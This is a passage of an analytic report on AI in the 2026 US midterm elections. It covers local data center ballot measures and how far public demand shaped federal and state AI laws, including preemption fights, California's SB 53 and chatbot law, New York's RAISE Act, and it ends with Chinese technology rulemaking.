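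News reports paraphrase the exit poll question in two ways. Gage describes it as being about AI and data centers, while Reason and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describe it as being about AI data centers. The difference matters a great deal here. A voter who is angry about a new power line could answer "major factor" to either wording. A voter who is afraid of human extinction but has no complaint about data centers could give that answer only if the question also asked about AI itself. (The television networks usually share an exit poll, so CBS's "over half" is probably the same finding and not a confirmation of it.)

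The question measured how much AI mattered to a voter, who could give the same answer about prices, health care and Iran. It didn't measure whether the voter would have chosen someone else if AI had never come up. When polls made people name a single issue, very few named AI. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) cites Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, as saying that AI came last in its post-election poll, at 1% of what drove votes. Pre-election polls had found between less than 0.5% and 3%.

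Suppose that 56 of 100 voters call AI a major factor, but 54 of them would have voted the same way anyway because of their party, their opinion of Donald Trump and the price of groceries. The exit poll would report 56%, even though AI decided only two votes. These numbers are invented, but the CBS results suggest that real voters behaved somewhat like this. Most voters who opposed data centers chose Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed a data center in their community, yet they still mostly voted for Republicans.

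Many voters also could not choose between candidates on this issue, because both held the same position. An NPR analysis from early September, carried by MPR News (2026), found that campaigns and outside groups had already spent more than $45 million on ads mentioning data centers. The two parties largely made the same argument, that data centers get too many tax breaks and drive up electricity bills.

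A small number of votes can still matter. If AI moves two voters in 100 from the Republican to the Democrat, the margin changes by four points, enough to reverse a 51–49 Republican win. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a related argument from Brad Carson, who leads Public First. He argues that politics is about combining groups of intense voters, and that gun control and abortion have swung elections without ever being the top issue for most people. This may become true of AI, but nobody has yet shown that a bloc of voters will punish a candidate over AI as gun owners do over gun control.

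Campaign professionals disagreed about whether messages on AI and data centers worked. In almost half of the key battleground races, the House Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI or data centers in its redbox, according to Hashim and colleagues, and technology was the sixth-largest topic of Democratic ad spending. Yet operatives from both parties told the New York Post just before the election that messages against data centers were performing poorly. After the election, the campaign group Climate Power publicized a Hart Research poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). That advantage matters little if the issue didn't change votes, and Climate Power has reasons to promote the issue.

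Very little of the campaign was about catastrophic risk. One ad in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate race after calling for a ban on superintelligence and describing AI as "the existential crisis of our time". A candidate can therefore take that position and win a competitive state, but his victory doesn't show that the position helped, since he also tied AI to jobs and affordability and was defending a seat that Democrats already held. A more typical redbox message attacked Republicans for supporting $80 billion in tax breaks for data center developers.

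### Why residents object to data centers

A data center is a building full of computers, and the largest ones for AI use as much electricity as a city. Developers promise construction jobs, investment and property tax revenue, but a finished data center employs few people for its size. Residents complain that data centers strain the power grid and water supply, cover a lot of land, and make noise day and night from their cooling systems and backup generators, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

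Electricity bills are probably the strongest complaint about data centers. When demand rises faster than supply, power prices rise for everyone on the grid. A utility that builds new lines for a data center may also spread part of the cost over all its customers. Fortune (2025) reported that the issue helped Democrats win in Virginia and New Jersey in 2025.

Some of the anger is about fairness. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centers may cost the state about $3.3 billion. An organizer in El Paso told Ruddock that rural people had noticed officials closing schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centers. In other places, residents mainly object to pollution. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) connects the November votes to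 a fight that Black environmental organizers have been waging for years.

### Who can refuse one

Local governments have more power over data centers than over almost anything else in AI. A developer usually needs land with the right zoning, and a city council, county board or township decides whether to change the zoning or issue a special permit, normally after a public hearing. State regulators decide how the utility may charge for new power lines, state agencies issue environmental permits, and state legislatures grant tax breaks. Congress has little say over an ordinary private site.

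This gives residents a route to officials that people worried about superintelligence lack. They can name the building, find the meeting and vote out the council members. Some winners of national races have much less power over data centers than their campaigns implied. Sherrod Brown, who beat Husted in Ohio, said in a victory speech, "I do not work for data centers" (Hendrix, 2026, *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech*), but a US senator can't refuse a zoning permit in Ohio.

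Under a moratorium, a local government stops accepting or approving applications for a fixed period, often six months or a year, while it writes permanent rules. It can then adopt limits, extend the moratorium or let it expire. Projects that already have permits usually go ahead. A state can also impose a moratorium, which has far more effect because developers can't avoid it by moving to the next county.

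Ballot measures let residents vote directly on data centers. In some places residents collect signatures to put a ban on the ballot, and in others they force a vote on a zoning change the council has already approved. Councils can also put questions on the ballot, and some of these are advisory, so officials may ignore the result. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which tracked the measures, also includes limits on a facility's power use, agreements with developers, and rules that would require voters to approve future projects.

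Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Trapnell reports that Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, which excludes the largest AI facilities. Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana banned all data centers. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes reporting that Perry, Ohio, put financial and operating conditions on large developers that want tax breaks, and that Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter.

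### How many measures passed

The published counts differ because they come from different times and count different things.

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 33 | Results against data centers that were final or leading late on election night |
| At least 38 | Places with bans or restrictions, in a column by Casey Newton |
| 39 of 41 | Contests that opponents of data centers had won, in an early count |
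| 40 of 41 | Contests that opponents had won, in Ballotpedia's count of November 6 |

The figure of 33 comes from Times Republican's *Voters across the country reject data centers* (2026), 38 from Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), 39 from Reason and 40 from Mills. Mills's figure is the best count of who won. It combines 27 measures voters approved that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them with 13 they rejected that would have supported or helped construction, so it is not a count of new restrictions. Redbud's tracker puts both kinds in a single "Restrict" column, which probably explains why the election-night figure exceeded 27.

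The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centers and other developments. They may have objected only to the extra paperwork for the other developments.

Opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 contests, but residents mostly put these questions on the ballot where they were already organized and angry, so the places aren't typical. Polls are better evidence that opposition is widespread. They include the CBS exit poll and an October poll by Bowling Green State University, in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers. The opposition also crosses party lines. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said in a Newsweek webinar that Democratic and Republican areas voted much alike on the local measures.

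### What the votes actually stopped

The number of local measures can't be used to work out how many data centers were blocked, let alone how much computing power AI companies will lose. A ban in a small Ohio city applies only in that city. Some measures responded to specific projects, but others were precautions in places where developers may never have wanted to build, and the advisory votes blocked nothing by themselves.

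The most quoted estimate of the effect comes from Goldman Sachs. On the morning after the election, the bank warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in American data center capacity, as Hashim reports. The forecast covered much more than the 41 local measures, and it included projects that moratoria might affect without stopping them. If, hypothetically, two-thirds of the affected capacity moved elsewhere without delay, only 15% of the planned expansion would be late. If all of it waited a year, the delay would noticeably affect AI companies. Nobody yet knows what share would actually move.

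The new governors may matter more than the local measures. Democrats who took hard positions against data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which all have many data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had campaigned for a moratorium until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions. None of the three had taken office by early December, so they could not yet carry out what they had promised.

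Public opposition appears to have changed some politicians' positions before the election. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told the Newsweek webinar that Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Mamo took this as a sign of public pressure but had not seen the governors' private polling. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, which suggests that the shift did not decide either race.

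### Power bills or AI risk

Opposition to data centers may well be partly about AI itself. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls them "a convenient proxy" for larger debates about the future, including the wealth and influence of technology billionaires. Persily argues that wider anxiety about AI affects how people see the buildings, but doesn't think concerns about bills and water are irrational. In Buchanan's focus groups, participants called data centers "soulless" places where nobody works, and some wondered whether companies would use them for surveillance. Learning that data centers also run Netflix and GPS did little to persuade some participants, because those services already worked fine. Mamo heard people say that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control.

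People who hold this view can also point out that residents have few other ways to object to AI, since no local hearing decides whether OpenAI should train its next model. If people worried about jobs or human extinction can vote only on a data center, they will use that vote, and their reasons won't appear in the text of the measure. Advanced AI also needs enormous amounts of computing power, so rejecting a data center puts pressure on the companies, whatever the motive.

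The case on the other side is stronger. Residents complain most often about electricity, water, noise, land and taxes, and Reason identifies higher power prices as voters' main concern. The measures regulate power capacity and zoning, and they treat a data center that trains the world's most powerful AI the same as one that stores hospital records. Opposition also falls when conditions improve, as it did in the AI Policy Institute's June poll when the alternative to a local ban was a data center with safeguards. Someone who mainly feared losing control of AI would have little reason to be satisfied by those safeguards.

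The motives also differ in what would satisfy each voter. A resident who worries about the power bill would be content if the developer paid for its own electricity or built in the next state. Neither would satisfy a resident who worries about superintelligence. In the column that Newsroom America summarizes, Newton similarly notes that AI labs can move data centers to other states, other countries "or even into space". Most of what the November voters demanded would allow AI development to continue elsewhere at about the same speed.

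So the local votes are best understood as public demand to address everyday AI harms, mixed with distrust of the AI industry. They may slow advanced AI if enough states adopt moratoria, but that would be a side effect, and people who want a slowdown can't rely on it. AI companies could win back many residents by paying for power plants, recycling water and giving up tax breaks. They would then have permission to build data centers without having agreed to any model testing.

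The revolt can still help campaigners for rules on catastrophic risk. It has produced experienced local organizers, and politicians in both parties who have found that they can oppose technology companies without being punished for it. Mills reports that respondents in Cygnal's post-election poll put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries that Democrats should crack down on. These voters would apparently welcome tougher rules, but only 1% of them said that AI had driven their vote.

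## Whether public demand has changed American AI law

Public demand has probably done more to keep Congress from blocking state AI laws than to produce new laws on catastrophic risk. It also helped bring about rules on chatbots and children. A few state legislators, expert advice and what the companies were willing to accept influenced the laws on the most advanced AI more than public demand did.

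A popular law may pass for reasons that have nothing to do with its popularity. Public demand deserves credit for a decision if:

1. the demand came before the decision;
2. officials knew about it;
3. they acted differently because of it;
4. other causes explain the decision less well.

The first two conditions are usually easy to check. The third is hard because it depends on what officials would have done if the public had been silent, and their own explanations change with the occasion. In June 2026 Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put her name to a federal AI bill and wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). In December, after her party had won both houses of Congress, she argued that voters had asked for such rules (Trahan, 2026, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*).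 Both accounts may be true, but a politician would prefer to give the second after an election.

### What researchers know about opinion and policy

The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known study of this question in 2014. They collected 1,779 survey questions asked between 1981 and 2002, each about a particular change in national policy, and checked whether the change happened within four years. For each question, they estimated what people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of the income distribution wanted. They also recorded which of 43 major interest groups supported or opposed the change.

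Gilens and Page found that the views of middle-income people, taken alone, predicted policy fairly well, but this relationship almost disappeared once they controlled for what affluent people and interest groups wanted. A policy change happened about 18% of the time when one in five affluent people supported it, and about 45% of the time when four in five did. For middle-income people, the rate stayed near 30% no matter how many supported the change.

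Middle-income Americans still got much of what they wanted, because affluent people usually wanted the same things. This overlap is also the study's main weakness. Bashir (2015) argued that the statistical model tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income people, and that it explains little of why some policies pass and others don't. In another reanalysis, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the questions, and that the affluent got their way on 53% of those. With 185 cases, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so 53% is statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

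Defenders of the original finding can reply that counting majorities discards information. If 90% of affluent people and 55% of middle-income people support a policy, the two groups count as agreeing, even though support is much higher among the affluent. But comparing levels of support also has problems. One participant in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens”?* (2026), an exchange about this research, considers a policy that the affluent overwhelmingly oppose. If it is more likely to pass when the poor oppose it even more, the participant argues, it is odd to call that an advantage for the affluent.

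Two of the study's other findings matter more for AI than the dispute about income. Interest groups had independent influence, and the system strongly favored the status quo. When about 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. If AI rules followed the same pattern, one with 80% support in the polls would be somewhat more likely to fail than to pass.

The public is more likely to get the policy it wants when an issue is salient. In earlier work, Page and Robert Shapiro compared changes in American opinion with changes in policy from 1935 to 1979. The two often moved in the same direction, especially when the shift in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. They concluded that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, though they warned against assuming that responsiveness "pervades American politics". Lax and Phillips (2012)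 studied 39 policies across the fifty states and found that state policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, and more often on salient issues. This link with salience agrees with Culpepper's account of quiet politics in Europe and Japan.

AI regulation is popular, but few voters consider it their top issue, so this research predicts that the public will usually have little influence over it. The public should have more influence when a decision gets enough publicity that voters might remember it.

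### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025, the House passed Donald Trump's budget bill with a provision barring states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The provision drew so little attention that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known it was there and would have voted no.

On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from Trump's tax bill. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the ban had been the top priority of major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, and that White House technology advisers also supported it. Public demand seems to have outweighed both groups' support for the ban.

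The margin exaggerates the victory. Even Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the Senate push for the ban, voted to remove it. Democrats held 47 seats, so the contest was over the four Republican votes they needed for a majority of 51. Once those four were certain, the other Republicans had no reason to go on record for a provision that was going to lose. Their reluctance still suggests they thought it was unpopular.

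Some of those Republicans thought their states already had good AI laws, and some worried that the ban would put popular internet grants at risk, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). State officials were also defending their own powers. Goodwin's *Federal AI moratorium dies on the vine* (2025) reports that governors of both parties criticized the ban, which would have halted more than 1,000 bills in state legislatures. Forty state attorneys general had written to Congress against it, and 17 Republican governors did so a few days before the vote. Governors and attorneys general would probably have objected even if the public had never heard of the ban, because officials rarely give up authority.

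Among senators, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, is the most revealing case. Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices, so she had a home-state industry to defend. She first agreed with Cruz on a five-year ban on state AI laws, with exemptions for child safety and artists. Child-safety groups and other critics objected that the exemptions were too weak, because a state law would lose its protection if it put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. By the end of the next day she was a lead sponsor of the amendment to remove the ban, as EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) reports.

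Public opinion can't have changed much in a day, but Blackburn heard something different about the deal from organized groups. Her statement after the vote, quoted in Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025), mentioned her work with parents and state legislators. The losing side similarly blamed "outside interests" on the Senate floor, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Still, those groups had leverage because senators expected voters to care about children. A coalition of software companies with the same legal objection would probably not have changed her mind overnight.

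The White House tried again to enact the ban, this time through a defense bill, Trahan writes. When that failed, it ordered the Justice Department to act against states with their own AI protections. The December 2025 order defied voters in states as different as California and South Dakota, according to *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters*. Trump and his advisers knew how the Senate had voted and chose an executive order, which didn't need a vote in Congress. Even so, the order told officials not to propose overriding state laws on child safety.

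An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can make states spend money defending their laws. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since that December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, offered defenders of state AI laws a compromise. Their 269-page draft Great American AI Act would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years but required audits of the leading AI companies twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates objected too, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). An AI safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced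 AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. Reactions that fast come from staff who follow Congress for a living, but those staff could cite a year of polls and a 99–1 vote when they told members that preemption was dangerous.

### A veto and a lighter law in California

California's first major bill on catastrophic AI risk failed despite public support. SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to have a safety plan and the ability to shut a model down, and allowed the attorney general to sue them over catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

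Polls that the bill's supporters commissioned had found large majorities in favor, but a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which described the bill quite differently, had not. Newsom knew about the support, which included a public letter from Hollywood actors and directors and an endorsement from Elon Musk. OpenAI, Google, Meta, venture capital investors and several of California's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill.

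Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Two weeks earlier he had told a technology conference that he worried about a chilling effect on developers, particularly those who release their models openly. Nobody outside his office can say how much these objections came from conviction rather than lobbying. But voters had given him little reason to think they would punish him for the veto, and he evidently didn't expect them to.

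Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It leaves out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its rules on liability for catastrophic harm.

Public opinion in California hadn't changed much in that year, so it can't explain why the governor rejected one bill and accepted the other. Two other things had changed. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise on rules for advanced AI. The group included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow it. Newsom cited the report when he announced the new law. The companies also had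 less to fear from the new bill, and Anthropic endorsed it.

SB 53's requirements are so light that Elon Musk's company xAI complies by publishing a cursory description of its safety practices, and Bullock sees no realistic way for the state to demand more. Public demand may still have mattered, because the governor had vetoed a popular safety bill and needed something to offer in its place. Without that demand, he could have let the subject drop.

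### New York's RAISE Act

New York offers a cleaner comparison because its governor had to choose between two versions of the same law. Alex Bores's RAISE Act passed both houses of the legislature by wide margins in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to decide. Technology companies and their trade groups lobbied for a veto or major changes. More than 150 parents asked her in a letter to sign the bill unchanged.

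She signed it in December, but only after legislative leaders agreed to amendments that replaced much of the text with text from California's law. The maximum fine for a repeat violation fell from $30 million to $3 million. Bullock notes that the transparency requirements are now substantially identical to those of SB 53.

The parents did not get the original text they wanted, but they did get a law, which the companies might have prevented if the decision had been theirs. Timing may also have helped the bill, since Trump issued his order against state AI laws about a week before Hochul signed, and a Democratic governor had good reason to be seen defying it. Public pressure probably made a veto unattractive, while the companies and California's example determined what the law would require.

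### Chatbots and children

Rules on chatbots come closest to passing all four parts of the test. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. In January 2025 Steve Padilla, a California state senator, introduced SB 243, and Garcia campaigned for it. In August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his death. Parents testified to a US Senate committee in September, and Newsom signed SB 243 in October.

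The law requires companion chatbot companies to tell users they are talking to a machine when this isn't obvious. The companies must also have a procedure for users who mention suicide and remind children every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. The parents' demands came first, officials heard them in person, and Newsom referred to the tragedies when he signed the law. No company or state agency had a comparable interest in passing it.

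It makes sense to count the bereaved parents' advocacy as public demand because their influence depended on a public that would be appalled by what they described. This holds even though few people took part and professionals helped them.

Public demand had limited influence. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless they could show the chatbots weren't foreseeably capable of certain harms. He worried that it would effectively ban minors from using such tools. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported that same month that Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group behind the bill, had responded with a ballot measure. OpenAI filed a rival measure, and in January 2026 the two organizations merged their proposals. The prospect of a public vote led OpenAI to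 negotiate within three months.

Public pressure also protected state child safety laws. Blackburn's compromise and Trump's executive order both exempted these laws from federal preemption, but not laws on catastrophic risk. This suggests that politicians in both parties considered it too risky to override child safety laws.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it had not become law by early December. It would outlaw superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal AI department. The pressure behind it came partly from the public, through petitions and letters to Congress, and partly from people who work on AI. Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026) describes criticism of Congress for doing nothing after AI insiders warned of extinction.

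The bill's failure so far is weak evidence that Congress ignores the public. Republicans controlled Congress, the bill was less than three months old, and most bills fail. It is also unclear whether most voters want it. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, most voters preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems. If Congress passed such standards and rejected the ban, it would be doing what most of those respondents preferred.

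### How much weight public demand carried

The grades below are judgments. "Strong" means the decision would probably have gone the other way without public demand, "moderate" means demand made a real difference alongside other causes, and "weak" means the outcome would probably have been much the same without demand.

| Decision | Strongest other cause | Weight of public demand |
|---|---|---|
| California's chatbot law, 2025 | Lobbying by child-safety groups | Strong on passing a law, moderate on its content |
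| Senate vote against the ban on state AI laws, 2025 | State officials guarding their powers | Moderate |
| Failure of later preemption bills | State officials, unions and Democratic leaders | Moderate |
| Signing of the RAISE Act, 2025 | Company lobbying and California's example | Moderate on signing, weak on content |
| SB 53, 2025 | Expert advice and company acceptance | Weak to moderate |
| Veto of SB 1047, 2024 | Company lobbying and the governor's own doubts | Demand existed and lost |
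| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Republican control of Congress | None yet on the law |

The public had the most success on chatbots, where the harm had identifiable victims. It also had more influence over whether preemption passed than over what the laws on advanced AI required. Gilens and Page's findings would suggest this, since a bill can be blocked at many points in the American system, and opponents of preemption needed to win at only one of them. The pattern suggests that general worry about AI may not lead to strict rules for the most advanced systems.

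AI incidents aren't in the table because most of their influence came later, starting in 2026. No accident with an advanced AI system explains SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

### The shift of 2026

For more than a year, the Trump administration had dismissed most worries about dangerous AI. After Anthropic announced in April 2026 what its Mythos model could do, officials began to talk about balancing innovation with safety. The White House set up a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test the hacking abilities of new models before release. Some officials considered requiring licenses, as the government does for drugs. On June 12, the administration used export controls to bar foreigners from using a related model, Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public. Bullock attributes all these changes to Mythos.

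Public opinion is a poor alternative explanation for why the administration changed course in April and not a year earlier. In the Annenberg surveys, views on whether the government was doing enough about AI barely changed between the spring and the summer, and steady concern can't by itself explain the timing.

The next push came from AI company employees, who asked Washington in the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signers on the first day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, rather than an immediate slowdown.

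OpenAI also endorsed the letter as a company, so it was less of a revolt than it might seem. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the company's statement. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI had paused its own model training because of it.

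Axios also reports that the campaign for a slowdown was once made up of skeptics, academics and opponents of local data centers. Public campaigners therefore called for a slowdown before the insiders did, which satisfies one condition of the test. But the insiders' stated reasons concern what they saw at work. In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the first reason he gave was the sudden speed of AI development since the summer. Altman and Musk responded favorably.

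Commercial interest could instead explain Amodei's position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead loses less than its rivals if they all slow down. Karpf's larger objection is that Amodei shouldn't decide the pace of AI at all, which is an argument for giving the public more say whatever his motives.

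The White House responded with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that the heads of the leading AI companies signed on September 29 and that Trump called "morally binding". It provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators, but leaves the companies to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a response to an alarming run of AI safety failures. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

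Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force meant to coordinate federal work on AI. ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026) quotes his announcement, which put keeping America's lead first and then promised to protect the interests of all Americans. Jay Clayton leads the four-member team, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments* reports that the team is to coordinate among consumers, AI companies, the government and religious groups.

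The timing, a month before the midterms, and the mention of consumers and churches suggest that the White House had voters in mind. If so, public demand may have affected how the administration wanted to appear, but it had little visible effect on substance. The accord adopted the popular idea of outside evaluation but did not require anyone to comply with the evaluators.

The election changed who will write the next law, as industry leaders had expected. Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, reported in early October that they were bracing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House. Hashim predicts that a bill requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models will pass Congress early in 2027, though Trump would still have to sign it. One reason Hashim gives is that AI companies will soften their opposition to avoid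 angering Congress.

The content of that bill may come largely from insiders. On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five:

- required risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- evaluators who work inside the companies with access like an employee's
- a speed limit on AI systems that build better AI systems
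- government powers to pace the most advanced development

In the same essay, Anthropic's CEO disclosed that the company had delayed training a new model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

The next day Trahan announced changes to the FRONTIER Act, which she and Obernolte had introduced that summer. The new version would also put independent evaluators inside the largest companies and let the government pause models whose developers fail to control catastrophic risks. Trahan says it reflects months of feedback from many groups, so the resemblance doesn't prove she copied Amodei. But few voters have ever asked for embedded evaluators, which specialists worked out as a way to meet the public's broader demand that somebody check the companies.

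On present evidence, insiders and incidents account for most of the timing and nearly all of the detail of the 2026 proposals. The public's main contribution was to make regulation safe for politicians to support, and perhaps to give control of Congress to the party more willing to pass it. The text of the 2027 law could change this estimate. If it matches what Anthropic and OpenAI have already endorsed, insiders probably shaped it. If it includes a moratorium on data centers or makes developers strictly liable for harm, even when they have been careful, public pressure is the more likely explanation.

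Voters may also lead lawmakers to focus less on catastrophic risk, because people don't notice when a rule prevents a disaster. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) argue in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that Democrats need AI policies that people notice in their daily lives to keep their majorities.

### Whether public demand produces bad rules

Some opponents of AI regulation accept that the public can force politicians to act, and see this as the problem. They think politicians under pressure want to pass something quickly and may not care much whether it works. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state AI laws that would stay in force after the vote and nearly 1,000 more bills on the way. Google can afford lawyers to deal with these, but a small company would have trouble just reading them all.

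California's Proposition 65 shows how a popular law can go wrong. Voters approved it in 1986 to require warnings about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. Businesses found it safer to warn about nearly everything, and Californians now pay little attention to the warnings they see in parking garages and on furniture. A popular AI law could similarly fill the internet with notices that few people read. Newsom raised a similar objection to AB 1064, that a bill meant to protect teenagers from harmful chatbots might also cut them off from useful ones.

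This is a serious argument about how to write AI laws, but a weaker one for keeping the public out. Evidence from California and New York indicates that public demand rarely determines the details. Legislators, academics and company lobbyists wrote the details there, and the most common fault of the resulting laws on advanced AI is that they require too little. xAI's thin safety document is the result of a compromise with industry, not voter demand.

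Insiders write rules that serve themselves when no one else is paying attention. OpenAI and Anthropic each argued for the system they would prefer to operate under. OpenAI's 2026 proposal for a federal framework described preemption of state laws in far more detail than the measurements, thresholds and assessors that oversight would depend on, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic wanted state rules to stay unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposal, Quartz (2026) reported.

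Having no law also causes problems. When the administration decided that Fable 5 was dangerous, it had no statute designed for this, so it used export controls, which gave the company no due process. Bullock thinks this is a good reason to legislate before the next emergency, though he thinks the Great American AI Act should not pass in its original form.

Illinois's new law is the first in the country to require annual independent safety audits of the leading AI companies, which fits the broad public support for independent review. But the companies choose and pay their auditors, and Bullock expects the auditors to compete for business by being lenient. He proposes a federal agency that would license auditors, set minimum standards and be able to revoke licenses. He doesn't blame the law's drafters, because a state government lacks the staff and expertise to run such a system. The public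 is unlikely to call for auditor licensing, but the proposal still depends on public demand for the audits themselves.

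## How public complaints have shaped technology rules in China

Public anger has changed Chinese technology rules several times. The clearest case was in 2021, when an outcry over the treatment of food-delivery riders led regulators to include worker protections in the country's first regulation on recommendation algorithms. The complaints that worked were mostly about visible harm by companies people could name. So far, catastrophic AI risk involves no visible harm and no specific company to blame, and Chinese policy on it has come from scientists and officials.

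### Why unelected officials listen

Chinese leaders don't face competitive elections, but they worry about unrest. An unanswered complaint can turn into a protest, and a protest can damage the career of the official who failed to prevent it, so local officials have a reason to settle grievances early.

Public complaints also give leaders in Beijing a way to learn what local officials are doing without relying on those officials' own reports. King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, argue that severe criticism of a local leader is valuable to the party, which can replace him and look responsive. Legitimacy is another reason to respond to complaints. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, cite research suggesting that people in rural China support the regime more when the government responds well to their requests.

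These motives apply to some complaints about AI more than others. Fear of unrest makes the government more responsive to groups that could stage large street protests, such as riders or taxi drivers. The need to check on local officials gives national leaders a reason to act on complaints that a city is ignoring AI fraud, but not to reconsider a policy they chose themselves.

### Where a complaint can go

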